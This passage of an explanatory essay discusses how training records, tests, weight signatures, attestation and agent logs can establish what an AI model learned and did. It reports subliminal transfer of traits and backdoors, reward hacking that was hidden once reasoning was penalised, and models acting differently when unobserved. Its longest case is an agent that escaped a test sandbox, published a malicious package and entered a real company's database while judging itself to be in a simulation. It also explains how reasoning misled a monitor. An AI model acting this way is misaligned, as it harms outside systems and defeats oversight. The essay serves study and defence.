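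Deliberate attacks make it even harder to predict a model's behavior from its training data. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoned examples with little effect on their own can become harmful when a developer mixes them with clean ones. A regulator who approved every dataset separately might therefore miss a dangerous combination.

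### When origin says more than content

The strongest argument for keeping provenance records comes from *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025), which found that a model can pick up another model's traits from data unrelated to those traits.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the basic experiment. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a particular animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed any output that wasn't a properly formatted list, then fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the lists. For comparison, they trained another student on lists from a teacher that had received no such instruction. Finally, they asked both students to name their favourite animal.

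For several animals, the first student named the teacher's favourite much more often. Cloud and colleagues had found the same effect with code and written reasoning instead of numbers, and had passed on misalignment as well as harmless preferences. In the reproduction, some of the largest effects involved politicians. A student based on the Chinese model Qwen named Donald Trump in about 78 per cent of its answers after training on numbers from a teacher told to love him, compared with 0.06 per cent for the comparison student.

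An inspector who read the lists of numbers would probably have approved them. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish the numbers of a teacher model instructed to love pandas from ordinary ones, and it scored 0.53, barely better than chance. The inspector would have learned far more from a note that a model with those instructions had written the lists.

The signal is sometimes less well hidden. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced a teacher model's numbers with random ones, matching only how often the teacher used each number. In small Pythia models, the new lists still passed on 40 to 92 per cent of the effect. A statistician might detect such a signal by comparing the lists with clean ones from the same model, but would first need a record showing which lists were clean.

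The record also has to be detailed. Qwen wrote both the harmful lists and the comparison lists, so to tell them apart, a buyer needs to know what instructions the teacher had and whether anyone had fine-tuned it. Even a full account of the teacher's training doesn't establish what traits it has, so somebody must test the teacher too.

### Which models pass on their traits?

Cloud and colleagues found that the effect depended on the teacher and student being built from the same base model. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier result in which a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

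A simplified calculation shows why the base model could matter. Suppose both models start with weights θ, and that the teacher acquires its love of owls through a small change Δ. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. If the student takes a small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this direction and the teacher's own change is:

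Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

This can't be negative, whatever the input is. Training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers therefore tends to move it towards the teacher in general, and may also give it some of the teacher's preference for owls. The argument doesn't apply to models with different starting weights, because they have no shared θ.

Later experiments disagree about how strict the condition is. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, tried to pass on preferences for three animals between Qwen and OLMo models and failed in both directions. Tang and colleagues did get preferences to pass between different models, but the effect was usually much weaker. Their results for Pythia models with 160 million weights were:

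| What teacher and student had in common | Students with a stronger preference than every comparison student | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

When the teacher and student were different models, the strongest transfer of preferences often came after so much training that the student's general language ability suffered. But preferences transferred more easily when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible token, as in some commercial distillation. With that method, Tang and colleagues found an effect in 26 of 30 such pairs.

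*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) poses a more basic challenge. LoRA reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small add-on. The researchers found that the effect was strongest with a medium-sized add-on and vanished when they retrained all the weights. It also depended on using the same background instructions in training and testing. One student model chose wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers before training. After training, it chose them in 50.4 per cent of answers with the training instructions and 12.9 per cent without them.

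Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of particular settings. They are probably right that it is fragile, but the paper's title is too strong. Tang and colleagues have since produced the effect while retraining all the weights of a small Pythia model, and Dubiński and colleagues showed that it isn't limited to favourite animals. One teacher always tried to cheat in a chess game that it could win only by hacking. A student trained on this teacher's number lists tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model. However, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities, which carry more information than the numbers alone.

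A regulator should therefore record which base model a teacher came from and how the developer trained the student, as well as who wrote the data. If the base model is in doubt, comparing model weights can help identify it. But these details indicate only how likely a trait is to pass from teacher to student. In the reproduction by van der Weijden and colleagues, the Ministral model showed almost no effect, and some Qwen students became less likely to name the teacher's favourite animal. Somebody has to test a particular student to find out what it has learned.

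### Leaving dangerous material out

Some developers try to make a model safer by excluding material from its training. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 per cent to 81 per cent. The previous Kimi model had scored 33 per cent.

The removal doubled the model's failure rate on the test, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But the model could still hack, so a verified record of "no cyberattack material" would not establish that it couldn't. Hacking depends heavily on reading code closely and finding its flaws, which a model can also learn from ordinary programming. That is probably why so much of the ability survived, though the filter may also have missed some material. Outsiders could check for leftovers if they could search a verified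 copy of the remaining data, but confirming that there were none would not make the model any worse at hacking.

Filtering seems to work better against specialised knowledge that a model can't easily infer. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The filtered models scored much lower on tests of that subject and just as well on unrelated tests. They were also resistant to relearning the missing knowledge, even after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens about biological threats. This resistance matters most for open models, because anyone who downloads the weights can keep training them.

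However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt. A record showing that such information was excluded from a chatbot's training data is therefore less reassuring if the chatbot can search the web.

Conversely, a training record could list dangerous documents even though the released model no longer has the knowledge in them. Anthropic has studied ways to confine dangerous knowledge to particular parts of a model, so that the developer can remove those parts or switch them off after training. In both cases, a customer who wants to know what the model can do would learn more from testing it than from the list of documents.

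### Testing the finished model

Behavioural tests put a model in situations where it could do harm and record what it does. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic (2026) ran simulations with models from six developers, including its own, and some models sabotaged code or assisted fraud. A regulator probably could not have predicted these particular actions from a list of training documents.

Tests can miss rare behaviour, though. Suppose a chatbot gives no harmful answers to 1,000 test prompts. If its true rate of harmful answers were 0.3 per cent, it would have about a 5 per cent chance of passing (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰), so the regulator can be reasonably confident that the rate is lower. But a chatbot with a rate just below 0.3 per cent could still give almost 3,000 harmful answers a day if it answered a million similar prompts.

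The calculation also assumes that the test prompts resemble the ones people will use, and a backdoor breaks this assumption. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, and a student partly picked up this behaviour from the teacher's number lists. The student answered in French to 23.5 per cent of prompts with female names and to none with male names, so a tester who used only male names would have missed it. Similarly, some of the models that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code seemed well behaved until the researchers asked for answers formatted as a Python program.

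A training record can improve these tests. A tester who knows that a model learned from thousands of programs will think to write questions as code, and one who finds an odd phrase repeated in the data can try it as a trigger.

Models may also behave better when they recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic has added more realistic scenarios to its automated testing tool, Petri, to make tests harder to recognise. In another study, Anthropic's pre-release audit methods exposed models that researchers had trained to sabotage the company. The study's main limitation was its use of overt sabotage, since a model that quietly did slightly worse work on safety research would be much harder to catch.

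Interpretability researchers look for warning signs in a model's internal calculations, which could reveal a problem before the model acts on it. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), researchers have found internal features that resemble a "misaligned persona". Their activity predicts emergent misalignment, and changing it can strengthen or weaken the misbehaviour. In 2024, Anthropic found that a simple test of internal activity could detect when models with backdoors were about to behave dangerously.

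In much of this work, the researchers created the misbehaviour themselves, so they had known examples to compare. A regulator examining an unfamiliar chatbot usually has no such examples. If a detector finds nothing, the model may be safe, or it may have a fault the detector wasn't built to find.

### What outside reviewers can add

Companies run most of these tests on their own models, so it helps if an outsider checks both the evidence and the conclusions. Even preparing for an outside review can uncover missed evidence. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic's models broke into real computer systems during security tests that should have had no internet access. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It found a fourth only because gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates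 AI models, turned up transcripts that the search had missed.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined a February 2026 report in which Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from Claude models automating research as very low. METR, which had access to some unpublished material, did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion.

In a later review, from October 2026, METR assessed a different claim, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that available methods would detect a higher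 risk.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Readers of the public report could not have discovered this, which is a good argument for giving reviewers private access. But the public has to take METR's word for what the examples contain.

METR's agreement applies only to models about as capable as Anthropic's were in July. A more capable model could do more harm if it were misaligned, so the main reason for thinking the risk was low would no longer hold, even if Anthropic trained the new model on the same data.

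## Can records show which model ran and what it did?

A safety test applies to one model, so a customer can rely on the result only if the company is still running that model. Chain of custody is well suited to checking this, because the check only requires showing that the tested model and the running model are the same.

A model's name may not identify which version was tested. Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that it had trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5, the first with exercises that reward a model for accepting failure when it can't complete a task legitimately, and the second without them. Employees found the second version much more usable, so it became Mythos 5, though Anthropic now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. A test of the first version would have been weak evidence about the second. A report that named only "Mythos 5" wouldn't have shown which version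 the testers used, but a report that included a hash of the weights would have.

### Signed weights

The weights of a large model are stored in many files, so a developer signs a model by hashing each file, listing the hashes in a manifest and signing the manifest, much as the data vendor did with its medical answers. If a regulator tests a chatbot and publishes a signed list of its file hashes, a hospital that downloads the chatbot can hash its own copy and check whether it has the weights the regulator tested.

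This protects the hospital if somebody has altered the files on a public download site. *Introducing the LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI) for Trustworthy AI* (Ahi, Agrawal and Valizadeh, 2026) lists weight tampering, malicious add-ons and unsafe files among the threats to models from such sites. A signature can show who published the original files, but not that they were harmless.

Any change to the weights also makes the hash check fail, however small its effect. Companies often *quantise* a model, which means storing its weights less precisely to save memory. A quantised copy fails the check even if it behaves almost identically to the original, and someone has to test it to find out whether it does.

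Most customers never hold a model's weights. They send prompts to a company's servers, and the hash of a stored weights file doesn't show that the servers loaded that file. Xia and colleagues warn that a provider may advertise one model but serve a smaller or more heavily quantised one.

### Which model gave this answer?

One solution is for the server's hardware to identify the model. A chip with a secure enclave hashes the program and weights as it loads them, then signs the hashes with a key that the manufacturer built in. The hospital can compare this *attestation* with the regulator's list. It also needs evidence that the answers it receives came from the attested machine, such as the enclave's signature on each answer. Otherwise the company could keep one approved server for inspection and use others for customers.

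Attestation is fast but, as with training, the hospital has to trust the chip. A zero-knowledge proof of *inference*, the running of a finished model, avoids this. The company commits to the weights once, then attaches a proof to each answer that those weights produced it from the given input. Checking a proof takes milliseconds to seconds. Producing one takes much longer, as the costs that Xia and colleagues collected show:

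| System | Model | Time per token | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | 0.39 seconds | One A100 chip |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 0.69–0.94 seconds | Ordinary server processors |
| zkAgent | GPT-2 | 0.30 seconds | Ordinary server processor |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | 0.019 seconds | One H100 chip |

The figures aren't directly comparable, because the systems differ in hardware, security level and input length. zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove a single pass over a 2,048-token prompt. A model makes a new pass for every token it writes, so proving 500 such passes separately would take more than four days. DeepProve and zkAgent avoid this by proving the whole answer at once.

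Attestable's vendor reports a surprisingly high speed of 53 tokens a second, much faster than people read, on the largest model in the table. If other providers can match that, computing overhead will stop being the main objection to proofs for models of this size. But Xia and colleagues still call proof generation the bottleneck, and the largest commercial models are much bigger.

Other checks need less computation. Several providers can run the same prompt and refer any disagreement to a referee, which works if at least one provider is honest. A customer can also look for a statistical fingerprint in the model's internal activity, but this gives only a probability that the right model ran.

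### Prompts, tools and filters

Even a perfect proof that the tested weights produced an answer leaves out much of what determines a chatbot's behaviour. The company usually adds a *system prompt*, standing instructions that the user doesn't see. It may connect the model to tools such as a web browser, and it may run separate safety filters that block some requests or answers.

Anthropic's investigation of the incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests shows how much these additions matter. Anthropic reran Claude Opus 4.7 from parts of a transcript in which it had attacked a real company's website, and the model acted against the site in about 69 per cent of the reruns. After researchers inserted a note from the operator prohibiting access, it never did, although its weights were unchanged. The original tests also ran without the filters that Anthropic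 puts on its released models. The filters for Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth.

A regulator who tests a chatbot with its filters on needs a record of the filters as well as the model. A more useful manifest would include hashes of the system prompt, the filter programs and the tools' code, along with settings such as the confidence threshold at which a filter blocks a request. An enclave could attest to all of these if they ran inside it. A proof of inference, like a proof of training, would cover them only if its equations included them.

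Companies change prompts and filters far more often than weights, so each version needs a date. Some inputs can't be fixed in advance, such as the pages a web search will return next week, so the company has to record what the model received.

### Who should write an agent's log?

An AI *agent* is a model that acts through tools. It issues a command, reads the result and chooses the next command, sometimes thousands of times. A log of its work should contain its instructions, every command and result exactly as the agent issued or received it, and the time of each. The log should also identify the deployed version and list the passwords and permissions the agent had.

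Records of long tasks also need to include any summaries the agent worked from. When an agent's history grows too long for the model to read at once, the software *compacts* it into a summary, and the agent continues from that. This happened twice during Mythos 5's run. Researchers later asked the model, at many points in the transcript, whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers in which it accepted this possibility had fallen almost to zero, but jumped to about 40 per cent after the second compaction. An investigator who had the commands but not the summaries would be missing part of what the model was working from.

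The surrounding software should write most of this log, because every command has to pass through that software, which can record each one automatically. An agent that writes its own activity report can leave out a command or misdescribe it. By Duranti's standards, nobody has controlled how such a report is made.

Anthropic found some direct evidence of this weakness. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of its answers to one set of follow-up questions, but in 27 per cent when researchers described the answer as a private note that operators wouldn't read. An agent expects its operators to read its report, but the report may still be a useful guide to a long log if someone checks it against the commands.

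The surrounding software doesn't record everything either. If an agent takes over a second machine and leaves a program running there, the log will contain the command that started the program but may not show what the program did. Investigators can fill some of these gaps with other people's records, such as the network operator's traffic logs or the logs of the server the agent contacted.

The software can make a log tamper-evident by chaining its entries with hashes, as Liu and Sharma's Witnesses does during training. Someone who controls the whole log could still recalculate every hash, so the operator should regularly send the latest one to an outsider for a timestamp. After that, nobody can rewrite the earlier entries unnoticed. The agent shouldn't have permission to write to the log. These measures don't help with actions that the software never recorded.

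### What the Claude transcripts established

In the four incidents, Anthropic had given the models a *capture-the-flag* exercise, in which they had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it to them.

The transcripts number each action, so investigators could reconstruct the runs. Mythos 5 reached the internet at about action 30. By action 69, it had decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software, because a document in the exercise indicated that an employee of the fictional company would install a package of that name. It spent hundreds of actions looking for an email provider, a phone number and money. It published the package at around action 1,400, and 15 outside systems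 installed it. One of those systems leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a real security company's database.

Some facts were not in the transcripts. Anthropic believes all 15 systems belonged to security vendors scanning new packages, but the installations alone can't establish who owned them. The day after publishing its September account, the company corrected two details. PyPI had removed the package in under an hour, not about 90 minutes, and another model had got into one neighbouring system, not several.

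The logs also didn't stop the attacks, because nobody was reading them closely at the time. One run from January 2026 went unnoticed until August. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't detected the intrusions either. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), accepted that the company and its testing partner could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found no further incidents as severe.

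### What did the model believe?

The July account relied on the models' written reasoning. Mythos 5 wrote early on that if this were the real internet, publishing the package would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded that it was in a simulation and went ahead. Anthropic took this conclusion at face value and described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

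In September, Anthropic withdrew that reading after running experiments on the same transcripts of those three incidents. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the run on its own, and the copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in only about 1 per cent of its actions.

Researchers also edited the transcript at the point just before the model committed to its plan, then let it continue from there. When they added stronger signs that the system was real, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of reruns, up from about 11 per cent. It took actions outside the test environment about 45 per cent of the time with or without these edits. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its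 original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22 per cent of reruns.

Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing and that its behaviour was reckless. It did not settle whether the model really believed in the simulation. Tools that interpret a model's internal activity gave weak hints of unspoken doubt, but those tools can produce made-up explanations, and the company's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. The reruns seem more useful for safety than settling that question would be, because they show what it took to stop the model.

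They also changed the interpretation of another run. An internal research model had stopped its attack after recognising a real company, and the July account cited this as a cautiously hopeful sign about newer models. When researchers reran the model from that point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of attempts. The transcript accurately recorded that the model had stopped, but a single run can't show how often it would.

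Such experiments need a complete transcript and access to the same model, which is another reason to record the exact version. They have limits, since edited transcripts don't perfectly reproduce the original environment, and Anthropic relied heavily on AI models to classify the results. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript and agreed to give METR much wider access for an independent investigation.

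### Written reasoning as a record

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers use this text to monitor them. Anthropic tested an AI monitor that reviews transcripts after the fact, and the reasoning misled it about one Claude incident but helped it detect another. When the monitor could read Mythos 5's reasoning, it flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, apparently because talk of a simulation led it to treat the activity as harmless. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50 per cent. In the incident involving the internal research model, the monitor found nothing wrong in the commands and results, and would probably have missed the incident if the model hadn't written about the harm it had caused.

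Training can make this text less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for *reward hacking* (scoring well on a task without doing what its designers intended) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Over the run, hacking-related words in the reasoning became 61 per cent less frequent. But signs of hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26 per cent, and the share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

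If the signs of hacking track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned hacks fell only from 89 to 80. Someone who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

The penalty is the likely cause, because in a comparable run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the start. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the episode in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

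In the archivists' terms, the reasoning was an authentic record of what the model wrote but a poor record of what it did. The reliability of such text depends partly on how the model was trained, so a training record that shows whether training ever penalized the reasoning would help an investigator decide how much to trust it.

New tests can also change how far people trust old logs. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any current model on a test of how well models control their written reasoning, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the test didn't exist. Anyone who kept that model's reasoning as evidence now has a reason to treat it more cautiously.

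Discarding the reasoning would be a mistake, though. Anthropic's investigators still trust it and the models' answers to follow-up questions the most, mainly because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It seems safest to run two monitors, one that reads the reasoning and one that sees only the actions, and investigate when they disagree.

### Signed answers

A log or proof can also include judgements from outside the computer. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) gives the example of a company whose AI has designed a drug. A possible partner wants evidence that the molecule passes certain laboratory tests, but the company wants to keep the molecule's structure secret. In another example, an employer needs to know whether an employee is fit to work at heights, which depends on a physician's view of medical records that the employer shouldn't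 see.

The paper proves that if the only way to check a laboratory result or a physician's judgement is to ask for it again, no method can handle every case of this kind while keeping the data secret. The argument uses a simplified version of the drug example, a table with a row for each of 2ᵐ possible molecules and a column for each of m tests, filled in by tossing coins. The company asserts that some molecule passes every test. With 20 tests there are about a million molecules, and the chance that none passes every test is about 37 per cent.

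In that case, a dishonest company could pick a molecule at random, pretend it had passed every test, and send the same messages as an honest company with a successful molecule. The partner could catch the lie only by looking up that molecule's result, which requires its structure. So any method that reliably catches dishonest companies also lets the partner learn an honest company's secret. Similar molecules often behave alike, so real test results aren't coin tosses, and private checks may still be possible in particular cases.

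Signatures provide a general way round the problem. The laboratory signs each question q together with its answer a, using its private key sk:

σ = Sign(sk, (q, a))

The company then gives the partner a zero-knowledge proof that it has a molecule and validly signed results showing that the molecule passed. The partner can check the proof quickly and learns nothing else about the structure. Apart from the signatures, this requires only a secure hash function.

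The proof establishes that the company drew the right conclusion from the signed results, and the signatures establish that those results came from the laboratory, but the results could still be wrong. Chiesa and colleagues say their method assumes that the signer signs only genuine answers and keeps its key safe, but a genuine answer can come from a badly calibrated instrument or a physician who missed something in the records. Similarly, a chip running an AI model will sign the model's wrong answers, such as a hospital chatbot's recommendation of ten times the correct dose.

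A partner who doubts the laboratory could have the tests repeated. But that takes a physical sample, and anyone with a sample can analyse it to recover the structure the proof was meant to hide. So the two companies would have to agree on a second laboratory that both trust with the secret.
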